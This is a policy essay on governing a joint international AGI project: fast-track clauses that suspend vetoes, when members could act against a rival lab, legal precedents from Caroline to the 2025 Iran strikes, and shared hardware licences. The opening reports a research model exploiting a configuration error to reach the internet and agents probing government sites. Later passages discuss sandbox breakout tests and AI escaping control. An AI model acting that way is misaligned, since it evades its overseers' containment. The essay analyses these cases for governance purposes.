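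In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the second pause in three months. Before resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found.

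Like Anthropic, OpenAI held back while its competitors kept going. But the August work did not prevent the September incident, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to restart. In Hastings-Woodhouse's project, restarting training after a pause could require a supermajority of the board.

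## Collective authorization of action against an outside project

Even if no emergency could suspend safety review, the members could respond to a warning by trying to stop the rival's system instead of hurrying their own. Some members would probably object to that too, so the project would have to decide whether it can override their vetoes to act against an outsider.

Action against an outside project is preemptive if the danger is imminent and preventive if the danger may arise later. Politicians often blur the two. The US government's 2002 security strategy promised to act against "emerging threats before they are fully formed" and called this preemption, though it was prevention. Many lawyers accept preemptive force in some circumstances, but very few accept preventive force without the UN Security Council's approval.

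### Measures from warnings to armed force

Most of the measures open to the members involve no force:

| Measure | Legal position | After a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning the rival and its government | Lawful | The members lose some credibility |
| Sanctions on trade, payments or travel | Usually lawful, though trade treaties may limit them | The members can lift them |
| Cutting off chips, chip-making tools and rented computing power | Usually lawful, with the same limits | Sales can resume, but the rival may have found other suppliers |
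| Covert disruption of the rival's project | Often a breach of the other state's sovereignty, and possibly a use of force if it causes physical damage | The members can stop, but the rival may retaliate |
| Armed force | Unlawful without a valid claim of self-defence or Security Council authorization | The members cannot undo deaths or a war |

The milder measures are not always slower, since a laboratory that rents its computers could lose them in days.

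### The law of self-defence

The UN Charter bans states from using force against one another, with two exceptions. Under Article 51, a state may defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. The state must immediately report its actions to the Council. The Council can also authorize force against a threat to the peace, unless a permanent member vetoes the resolution.

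Lawyers have argued since 1945 about whether a state may strike before an attack arrives. Those who say it may usually rely on the Caroline test. In December 1837, a force from British-ruled Canada crossed the Niagara River and burned the American steamer *Caroline*, which was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He also required the action to be reasonable and not excessive.

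The United States and the United Kingdom, two founders in Forethought's plan, have vetoes in the Security Council, so they could block any resolution condemning the project. But they could not get the Council's authorization to act against a Chinese laboratory, because China also has a veto.

The UN General Assembly passed the Uniting for Peace resolution in 1950, after the Soviet Union had blocked Security Council action over the war in Korea. If a veto stops the Council from acting, the Assembly can meet within 24 hours and recommend collective measures. It used this procedure in 1956, after Britain and France had vetoed resolutions about the attack on Egypt, and in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

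The procedure fits a breakout badly. The resolution mentions armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, not for a threat. The Assembly can also only recommend action, and a recommendation needs two thirds of the states voting for or against, which is 129 if all 193 members do so. Nine governments that had kept most of the world out of their project would probably struggle to win 120 more votes.

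### Whether a breakout is imminent

The three-month warning clearly fails Webster's test, because it gives members plenty of time to deliberate. It also concerns a laboratory gaining a capability, not a government preparing an attack. If the members mainly fear that the laboratory will lose control of its system, they fear an accident, which Article 51 doesn't cover. International law has a separate plea of necessity for grave and imminent danger, but that plea cannot excuse aggression.

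A looser reading of imminence gives the members a better case. Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that imminence should depend partly on how likely and severe an attack would be, and on whether there would be another chance to stop it. The weeks before a laboratory automates AI research might be the last such chance, since its system could soon afterward be too widely copied or too powerful to stop.

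But Bethlehem was writing about terrorist attacks, and justifying action against a breakout requires a longer chain of predictions. The laboratory must get the capability, the capability must give its government a decisive advantage, and the government must then use that advantage to attack. If members give each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, the chance of an attack is one in eight. The severity of an attack might still justify action at those odds, but the action would be preventive, even if the members called it self-defence.

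### Buchanan and Keohane's scheme

Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, accept that waiting for certainty can be a mistake. Britain and France had better reason to see Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, they note, but by then the threat cost more to stop. They therefore propose to allow preventive force under strict rules, which would protect the basic rights of all people and not only one country's security:

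1. A state that wants to use preventive force makes a contract with a diverse group of other states.
2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council and agrees in advance to a later review.
3. After the attack, an impartial body judges whether both sides' claims were accurate and whether the force was proportionate.
4. Depending on the findings, the states that attacked or the states that opposed the attack face penalties.

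If the Council blocks the proposal, the state can take it to a coalition of democracies with similar rules. Buchanan and Keohane also address two ways a powerful state might escape judgment. The state might refuse to pay a penalty, so it could put money in escrow beforehand, as the United States and Iran did to end the hostage crisis in 1981. It might also veto the review, so the Council could decide in advance to treat votes about the review as procedural, since no member can veto a procedural vote.

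This is much stricter than Article 51, which lets a state report on itself and attaches no penalty to a false report. A joint AGI project could adopt most of it. Escrow would help collect a penalty from a hawkish member that had invented a threat, although a member in control of a working AGI might not care about losing the money. The penalty for wrongly opposing an attack is harder to defend. Without it, dovish members could block action at no risk to themselves, but the penalty might also pressure honest doubters into voting for a war.

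Banta (2018), in *Grasping neither war nor peace*, reviews the debate that followed. Critics feared that a general rule would license too many wars and that states would misjudge distant threats. Harold Koh argued that a state can't estimate how much force it needs against a danger that has not yet developed, so it has a reason to use as much as possible. Lister (2011), in *Are Institutions and Empiricism Enough?*, a review of Buchanan's later book, thought states would have incentives to judge wrongly in exactly these cases. Buchanan replied that these concerns justify caution but not a complete ban, and that powerful states might accept the rules because they need allies and credibility.

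*Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) raises a moral objection. Force normally needs a target that has made itself liable to attack, and a state that others only expect to attack hasn't yet done anything. Buchanan answers that a state can already be doing wrong by imposing a dire risk on others. That answer might apply quite well to a laboratory building AI recklessly. But if the project rushed its own unreviewed system into use, its members would impose the same kind of risk, and the laboratory's government could use the same argument to justify attacking them.

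Banta adds that the scheme pays too little attention to what happens after a war, and concludes that such rules would probably not have reduced the harm after the 2003 invasion of Iraq enough to make that war proportionate. Strikes on a few data centres would not require an occupation, so this objection is weaker in a breakout, unless the strikes led to a wider war.

Buchanan and Keohane themselves later became sceptical of the democratic coalition, partly because China and Russia would probably see it as an alliance against them. They preferred agreements in which a state consents in advance to intervention on its own territory. Members of a joint project could give this consent in the treaty, but an outside rival would not have given it.

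### The quarantine of Cuba

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval "quarantine" on 22 October to stop more weapons from arriving. The next day the Organization of American States voted 19 to 0 to recommend that its members take all necessary measures, including armed force. Uruguay abstained because its delegate had no instructions, then voted in favour a day later. Brazil, Mexico and Bolivia abstained on a passage that might have justified an attack on Cuba itself.

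American lawyers relied on the Charter's rules for regional organisations rather than the right of self-defence in Article 51. There had been no armed attack, and a broad reading of self-defence might have helped the Soviet Union justify similar action against American missiles near its own borders. The rules for regional organisations require the Security Council to authorize enforcement, but the lawyers argued that the organisation had only recommended the measures, not ordered them.

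This shows that a collective body can act within a day when the evidence is clear and the measure is limited. But the members had unusually good evidence, because the American government could show them photographs. They also voted after Kennedy had announced the quarantine, and the organisation had already excluded Cuba's government that January. A vote by nine founders on a plan that Washington had already announced would likewise be weak evidence of whether they believed the warning.

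The separate vote on the wider passage seems worth copying because it let governments support stopping ships without supporting an invasion.

### Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, shortly before it was due to start operating. Israel called the strike self-defence and said it had to act before the reactor started, because bombing a running reactor could spread radioactive material. This last-chance argument resembles the one for attacking an AI laboratory before it automates research. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike.

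Later evidence has weakened the case that Osirak proved preventive strikes work, which many people accepted for years because Iraq never built a bomb. In a 2011 study that drew on Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option before the strike but had no organised weapons programme. The strike forced Iraq to take a harder and slower technical route, but it also led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme, which American agencies failed to detect before the Gulf War.

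French engineers and international inspectors were watching the reactor, but almost nobody outside Iraq was watching the program that replaced it. Defenders of the strike can still argue that the reactor would eventually have given Iraq a bomb, and nobody can test that claim. An attack on an AI laboratory could likewise lead its government to rebuild the project in secret, with more money and determination, leaving the members with worse evidence about the next breakout.

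### The strikes on Iran

On 13 June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and military leaders. The United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. Both governments claimed self-defence, and the Security Council had authorized neither attack. Iran had enriched uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons, and the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had just found it in breach of its obligations. But in March the US director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, so on the public evidence the strikes look preventive.

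The strikes' effect on the programme was uncertain from the start. President Trump said the sites had been obliterated, an early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer verify what had happened to the highly enriched uranium. As in Iraq, the strikes damaged the buildings but made the programme harder to monitor.

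The attacks also escalated. On 28 February 2026, Trump announced "major combat operations", and joint American and Israeli strikes hit military, government and infrastructure sites, according to ABC News' *Tehran says overnight US strikes render ceasefire 'meaningless'* (2026). Talks in Pakistan in April produced no peace deal, and the two sides were still exchanging strikes in June despite a ceasefire.

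An interim deal followed in mid-June. Under the draft that American officials read to journalists, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, 2026). Iran still refused to give up enrichment (Liebergen, *Iran's uranium enrichment explained*, 2026). Trump said Iran had agreed to inspections, which Tehran denied (CBS News, *Trump says Iran "completely agreed" to nuclear inspections*). A day later, the IAEA's head said inspectors would visit the enrichment sites (India TV News, *Iran nuclear sites to face UN checks soon?*, 2026). On 27 June, RFE/RL reported another agreement to stop fighting (*US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*).

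A year after the first strikes, outsiders still depended on negotiators and inspectors to find out how much uranium Iran had. Military pressure may have helped bring Iran to that deal, but the case also shows that members who authorize a narrow attack may get a much wider war. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, whereas China, the most likely home of a rival AI laboratory, has hundreds.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

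*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments will threaten one another's AI projects whether or not anyone authorizes it. It calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. A rival that builds superintelligence endangers everyone if it loses control of it, and could dominate everyone else if it keeps control. Other states therefore have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and any state that expects this has a reason not to start one.

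The threats run from spying and covert disruption to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think strikes are probably unnecessary. They want governments to keep this stable in several ways:

- tell each other in advance how they would escalate
- build large data centres far from cities
- allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves customers
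- keep advanced chips away from governments and groups that threats might not deter

A joint AGI project could cite MAIM to justify threatening a rival, but it would also be an obvious target. Hendrycks and colleagues classify an international consortium as a less discussed version of the "monopoly strategy", in which one project controls the most advanced AI. They warn that an American project of this kind would invite attack. In Forethought's plan, America's partners would host half of the data centres, so they would be exposed to retaliation even if they had voted against threatening anyone.

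*Against racing to AGI* doesn't count MAIM as racing, because mutual threats would slow both sides down, but it objects that the threats could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

MAIM also depends on each side seeing what the other is doing, and a laboratory's progress is much harder to see than a nuclear attack. A government that strikes too early starts a needless conflict, and one that waits for proof may be too late. Under MAIM, each government must still judge warnings, but alone, and according to Hendrycks and colleagues a project can expect an attack if *any* rival finds its risk unacceptable.

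A more recent proposal, multi-sovereign deterrence, is meant to replace mutual threats with shared control. An international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips in a few secure sites, develop AI there, and be able to cut off access to the chips. Each member state would keep its own means to detect and halt dangerous work, including the organisation's own, ranging from shared off-switches to military action in extreme cases. Members would therefore gain power to stop work, which they would lose under a fast-track authority. This would protect them well against a takeover by the organisation, but it could tempt a member that was losing an argument to halt the work. The proposal would also do little about a government that kept its chips at home.

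### A treaty that allows protective actions

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, is the most explicit about force. It aims to prevent superintelligence rather than build AGI jointly, but it also has to deal with outsiders. It would allow "protective actions" against anyone trying to build superintelligence, whether or not their country has signed. These could include cyber operations, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware.

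The treaty attaches several conditions:

- There must be credible evidence that somebody is carrying out forbidden work, or imminently intends to.
- The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in urgent cases, sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council come first.
- The acting state must publicly explain what it is targeting and when it will stop.
- It may not use the action to take territory or change a government.

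In return, the other members promise not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression.

Any member can act alone without a prior vote, and the treaty's Executive Council, which at first consists of only the United States and China, reviews the action afterwards. But inspecting a suspicious site requires both countries' consent. Either country could therefore block an inspection of a site but could not stop another member from bombing it. The researchers hope that members will wait for the treaty's quick dispute procedure, which gives an accused member 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, but nothing forces them to.

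The later review has a similar weakness. The Council's decisions require consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. Buchanan and Keohane's procedural vote would fix this if the two countries accepted it.

The treaty may also require less evidence than it seems to. It presumes that unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, and its training limit is 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 took. If a country outside the treaty trained a model like R1, members could cite this presumption as grounds for an attack, even if the model was no more dangerous than one already in public use.

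The treaty justifies protective actions partly by Article 51 of the UN Charter, but members can give up only their own right to object, so a country that hasn't signed keeps its full protection under the Charter. The researchers answer that governments will defend themselves regardless of any treaty, and that clear rules make misuse less likely. That is reasonable, though clear permission could also make an attack easier to justify politically.

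The treaty has a more careful rule for tightening limits. The head of its technical body can lower thresholds at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. A joint project could apply that rule to chip cut-offs, which it can reverse if the warning turns out to be false, but the rule makes no sense for a bombing because the damage can't be undone.

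### Vetoes over attack and over speed

A simple extension of the earlier expected-loss example suggests when an attack would be worth its risks. With v = 0.5 and the project working at its ordinary pace, the expected loss was 0.325 if the rival was close and 0.160 if it was far behind. An attack that pushed a close rival far behind would reduce the expected loss by 0.165. If attacks succeed half the time, the average reduction is about 0.083, and if the warning is false, there is no reduction.

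If the attack also carries a 5% chance of a war as bad as an AI catastrophe, the expected loss rises by 0.05, and the members should attack only if they think the warning is more than about 61% likely to be true. If the attack were certain to work, that threshold would fall to about 30%. If the chance of such a war were 9%, they should not attack even if they were certain of the warning. Osirak and Iran suggest that members should be cautious about assuming success, and a low risk of war is hard to believe when the rival has nuclear weapons.

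These figures alone don't make an attack worse than a shortened review, which needed a warning about 57% likely to be true. Skipping review could harm people everywhere, including in countries with no vote in the project. The argument for requiring a more certain warning before an attack depends on other differences. An attack makes every founder a possible target, including those that voted against it. It probably also breaks international law unless the Security Council approves it, and the members can't undo it if better evidence arrives a week later. After a shortened review, the project can still send a model back to the reviewers if it has used the model only internally, but not if it has released it.

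The political scientist Inis Claude compared the Security Council veto to a fuse in an electrical circuit, because it stops the Council from acting when the great powers are in sharp conflict. Vetoes in a joint project would give less protection, because the country most likely to fight back would not be a member. The founders would themselves have to be cautious about acting against that country.

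The best argument against a high bar for authorizing action is that it might push a hawkish member to act alone. No vote in the project could stop the United States from using its own air force, and it bombed Iran in June 2025 without any collective approval. But the other members could still use their vetoes to keep the project's name, models and shared intelligence, as well as their own territory, out of the attack. That would make acting alone harder and give them some chance of staying out of the war.

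The approval threshold should therefore depend on the measure, not only on whether it targets an outsider. Members could make chip cut-offs easier to approve than a shorter safety review, because cut-offs are usually lawful and the project can reverse them. Covert disruption and armed force should need much wider agreement. In Forethought's draft, six founders with enough votes can approve an enforcement decision. If an attack required eight, any two founders could stop it, but a single founder that depended on trade with the rival could not.

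The members should also vote on each step separately, as the American states did over Cuba. Otherwise, by agreeing to a chip cut-off, a government could also be approving whatever came next if the cut-off failed. If the attack relied on one of the project's own AI systems, the safety reviewers would also have to approve that use, since a system built to disrupt computers could do great damage if it escaped control.

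## A sample fast-track clause tested on four cases

Emergency rules are easier to judge when they are written down and the votes and days are counted. The clause below is an example, not a recommendation. It covers only speeding up the project, not action against a rival.

The example has nine members with one vote each. Major decisions normally need eight votes, so any two members can block a decision, as in the story of the three-month warning. Forethought's draft already lets six founders decide if they have two thirds of the votes. A fast-track clause would change nothing in that draft unless it also weakened the American veto.

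1. Any member may report that a rival will probably have a listed dangerous capability within six months. All members meet within 48 hours.
2. Three neutral analysts, whom the members chose in advance, read the files in confidence and report by day 8. The members may vote only if the analysts find two independent signs of a breakout, at least one of them from a source that the reporting member doesn't control.
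3. By day 10, six of the nine members can suspend the member veto for 30 days. An abstention counts as a vote against.
4. During the suspension, a simple majority can halve the time left in the safety review and decide to use the system inside the project.
5. The review board can still refuse any step. The suspension doesn't cover releasing a system outside the project, sharing its weights, using force or amending the treaty.
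6. After 30 days the vetoes return unless seven members vote to renew the suspension. From day 60 of the suspension, renewal takes eight. When the vetoes return, the rest of the review goes back to its normal pace.
7. All members get the analysts' findings and a record of each vote within a day.
8. After the suspension, a panel on which the objectors hold most of the seats reports within six months. A member whose warning contradicted its own files loses its votes for two years and the money it put in escrow.

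The rising majorities follow Ackerman, but in shorter steps. The loss of votes also has a precedent in the European Stability Mechanism's 2012 treaty, which suspends the vote of a member in arrears until it pays and adjusts the voting thresholds.

Nearly all of the ten days before the vote are for checking, because an urgent message can travel fast. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an American system set up in 1959 to send critical intelligence to the White House. In its first year, it cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one.

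### A real breakout

Suppose a laboratory really is 90 days from automating AI research. One member has a source inside it. Another has records showing that the laboratory has moved most of its rented computers from serving customers to internal work. The analysts find that the two signs are independent, and on day 10 the members vote seven to two to suspend the veto.

The project's review normally takes 180 days and began on day 0, so 170 days are left on day 10. Halving the remaining time makes the system ready on day 95. The suspension has to last until then, which takes two renewals, on days 40 and 70. The seven supporters are just enough to pass the first renewal, but they need an eighth vote for the second.

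If one objector has changed its mind by then, the project finishes five days after the rival instead of 90 days after. If neither has, the vetoes return with 50 days of normal review left. The system is then ready on day 120, and the two objectors can still block its use.

The clause mostly postpones the objectors' veto from day 0 to day 70, so they decide with two more months of evidence. That could easily be worth having, but a government that wants the project to win the race will say that the clause fails in the case it was written for. Majorities of six, six and seven would let the seven supporters carry the project through to day 95. The same majorities would also let seven supporters do this on a false warning.

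### An invented breakout

Suppose a hawkish member invents the threat. It shows the analysts a forged document from a supposed spy, along with real satellite pictures of a new data centre. Both come from the member itself, so the analysts report on day 8 that the evidence doesn't meet the standard, and nobody votes. The false alarm takes up about a week of project officials' time.

The weak point is the second source. The hawkish member could give the story to an ally, which might pass it on in good faith as its own intelligence. If the analysts missed the connection, the members might vote for a suspension on day 10.

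Even then, the project couldn't use the system before day 95, so the story would have to convince seven other governments by day 70. The minimum length of the review therefore protects the members better than the first vote does. Some harm would come earlier, though. The rival might hear about the suspension and speed up. The project would also have done 60 days of review at half the proper depth, and the board would have to run the tests it had skipped.

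### An ambiguous breakout

In the ambiguous case, the analysts have a report of unusually fast progress and a rumour from a former employee. They decide by two to one that the signs are independent, but the rumour may have come from the same person as the report. In the earlier example, an even chance that one sign was copied from the other put the likelihood of a breakout at 41%, which was too low to justify speeding up.

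Five members vote for a suspension, two vote against and two abstain. The motion fails by one vote because abstentions count as votes against. In its emergency procedure, the European Stability Mechanism counts only votes cast. If the sample clause did the same and required two thirds, the motion would pass five to two. The rule on abstentions could therefore decide the hardest case, though few negotiators would spend much time on it.

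If there was no breakout, the members have lost nothing. If there was one, and a clear third sign turned up on day 40, they could vote again on day 50. The review would then end on day 115 at the earliest, 25 days after the rival. The clause allows this delay so that members don't act on weak evidence. A member that expects a rival's victory to be a disaster may reasonably think the delay too great a risk.

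### A slow approach

In the last case, the rival gets a little closer every quarter for two years. No single step looks like a breakout, and nobody raises an alarm. Each quarter the project's director shortens the review by 10% to keep up and treats the cut as routine scheduling, so the members never vote on it as a major decision.

The review takes 86 days after seven quarters and 77 after eight, both less than the 90 days the clause would allow in an emergency. Nobody has suspended a veto, so there is no suspension to expire or to investigate afterwards. The clause fails completely in this case because all its protections take effect only after an alarm.

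A fixed baseline would help more than a better emergency procedure. If the treaty made any review shorter than 160 days a major decision, the second cut would need eight votes. The members would also need regular reports that don't depend on anyone noticing a crisis. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes reports every quarter, and again whenever "effective compute", meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms, has grown by a fixed multiple. In 2025 the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind used multiples of two, four and six respectively.

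The choice of multiple affects the number of extra reports. If a project's effective compute grew by half each quarter, it would reach about 26 times its starting level after two years. By then, a doubling rule would have produced four extra reports, a fourfold rule two, and a sixfold rule one.

### Two alternatives to the clause

The members could also do without a fast-track, or let the largest member decide alone. The table assumes that the review board keeps its safety veto in every case and that every review takes at least half its normal time.

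| Case | Sample clause | No fast-track | Largest member decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real breakout | Ready on day 95 with eight votes by day 70, otherwise day 120 | Ready on day 180 | Ready on day 90 |
| Invented breakout | No vote, unless the analysts miss a copied source | Two objectors block it | Only the review board can stop it |
| Ambiguous breakout | Fails by one vote | Fails by three votes | Depends on one government's judgment |
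| Slow approach | No protection without a fixed baseline | The same | The same |

With free discretion, the largest member could halve the review on day 0 and finish on day 90, only five days before a project that won all three votes under the clause. Discretion is much faster only if the largest member can also overrule the review board. In the case where the threat is invented, the largest member may have made it up.

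Having no fast-track is safest against lies, and it causes no delay when everybody agrees, because eight votes can shorten a review anyway. But in a real breakout with two objectors, the project loses three months. Having no fast-track may also tempt members to get around the vetoes informally, through the kind of routine cuts that make the slow approach dangerous.

### Why an AI emergency is hard to end

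When a suspension expires, the members get their votes back, but they can't undo what the project did in the meantime:

- The project can delete a trained system, but not a copy that somebody has stolen, and its staff would still know how to train another. If the system has escaped human control, there may be nothing left to vote on. Hastings-Woodhouse expects loss of control over AI more powerful than people to be irreversible.
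- A safety margin is hard to restore once the project has built on work done without it. If engineers use a half-reviewed system to write code for the next one, a hidden flaw could spread, and reviewers would have to check all of that code again.
- A rival that sped up in response has no reason to slow down because a vote has lapsed in somebody else's project. It may not believe that the suspension is over, and it will have bought chips and hired people in the meantime.

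Losses from emergency lending are easier to repair because the European Stability Mechanism sets money aside to cover them, whereas no reserve could make up for losing control of an AI system.

A review afterwards may also come too late. If an invented warning got through all three votes, the suspension would end on day 100 and the panel's report would be due on day 280. By then the system would have been in use for about six months, and the member that lied might be impossible to punish. The most important checks are therefore those made before the system goes into use.

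### Steps that the project can take back

The members could give expiry more force by tying it to the computers. The kill switches in Forethought's plan would be a poor way to do this if one founder could use them alone, because that founder would have a veto that no vote could suspend. For example, the two objectors in the story could lose the vote on day 10 and shut down the computers on day 11.

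A shared licence avoids this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that a licence that expires is more reliable than a signal to stop, because whoever controls a chip can block the signal. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, work out how several states could share this power. Each chip would carry a secure processor that accepts new rules only if the participating states have signed them. The rules would expire after, for example, three months. A majority could extend the old rules, so one state couldn't coerce the others by refusing to sign new ones.

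The sample clause could use licences that last 30 days and need signatures from six of the nine members. The six members that voted for a suspension could then keep the chips running, and any four members could stop them by refusing to sign. Requiring all nine signatures would make a wrongful shutdown much more likely. If each member had an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing in a given month, there would be a 37% chance that at least one did. With six signatures, a wrongful shutdown would take four refusals in the same month, and the chance would be less than one in a thousand.

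Licences carry risks too. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state might secretly bypass the locks on its own chips and then refuse to sign licences for everyone else's. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) points out that anyone who stole the signing keys could keep any chip running, and that destroying all the keys would disable the chips permanently. It recommends keeping several backups and requiring several parties to use the keys together. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that a veto over training would give each holder enormous power. Holders would also need enough information about the training to decide, and some of it would be secret.

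The bigger problem is that this hardware doesn't exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that switches built into chips are still largely theoretical, and that new chips take years to design and even longer to replace older ones. A project that wants to use licences in a breakout would have to start work on the hardware years before the warning.

The parties could also split the model itself. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested how much training a party holding only some of a model's weights would need to recover the full performance. It concluded that splitting might work in some settings where training is very expensive. Splitting weights protects less than splitting an encryption key, because each extra part of the weights probably makes the rest easier to rebuild.

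Either method protects a model only while it is locked. To run the model, the project would normally have to reassemble it, and whoever controls the computer it runs on could copy it. Other methods would let several parties compute with a model that none of them can see. Martic and colleagues found these too slow for training large models, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists shared control as an unsolved problem. Members may not want shared control anyway. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a US-led project with allies, says participating states may want the weights themselves, partly because running a model in several countries is more efficient.

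Staged permissions need no new technology. The project could first use the system only on computers cut off from the internet, then let a few people use it for specific defensive work, and only later connect it to anything outside. The board would approve each stage separately, and each permission would end when the suspension does. Aarne and Petrie also discuss a ratchet, a rule that restrictions can be loosened but never tightened. A ratchet protects users against abusive new rules, but it would be a bad choice in an emergency, because the project must be able to tighten its rules again if the alarm turns out to be false.

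### If the strongest member ignores the clause

The obvious objection is that if the United States believed a rival was three months from AGI, it could take over the data centres on its soil and carry on alone, whatever the treaty said.

A precedent is the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use the atomic bomb against others "without each other's consent". Britain consented in July 1945 to using it against Japan, so the British veto was never tested.

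The promises to share information did not hold. In November 1945 President Truman signed a statement in favour of "full and effective cooperation". *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes what followed. When Britain asked for help with its reactors, Truman replied that the words covered only basic science. In 1946 Congress, which nobody had told about the wartime agreement, passed a law that ended technical cooperation. A secret emergency clause in a joint AGI project could fail in the same way, so the members' parliaments should approve it in advance.

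But Britain had uranium ore that the Americans needed. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally. Britain's share piled up far beyond its needs while the American programme ran short, so in November 1947 Washington reopened talks. Under the deal of January 1948, the United States got most of the ore and Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas. The deal also replaced the *Quebec Agreement*, which ended the consent clause. Britain did not regain what the treaty had promised, and according to Arneson, the Americans still shared less than Britain would have liked.

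Members of a joint AGI project would have more to withhold. Forethought lists refusing to sell chips or chipmaking machines, banning citizens from working on American AI projects, and closing markets to American AI. Aarne and Petrie note that no single state has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips.

These threats work at different speeds. Withholding chip-making machines would hardly affect a three-month sprint, because the project already has its chips. Selling to China instead, which Forethought also lists, would make little sense if the rival were Chinese. Shutting the data centres outside the United States would immediately halve the project's computing power. But if quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research, as Gan assumed, halving it would slow research by about 30%, so a three-month job would take a little over four months.

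Foreign staff might be the most effective lever in the short run, since they can stop work within a day. Forethought suggests that skilled people from other countries might be reluctant to help build AGI if it would leave the United States wholly dominant. Like most of the levers, this one weakens as the project nears AGI. Under the sample clause, the vote that needs eight members falls on day 70, 25 days before the system is ready. Partners that suspect a takeover would have to use their data centres, key pieces and staff by then.
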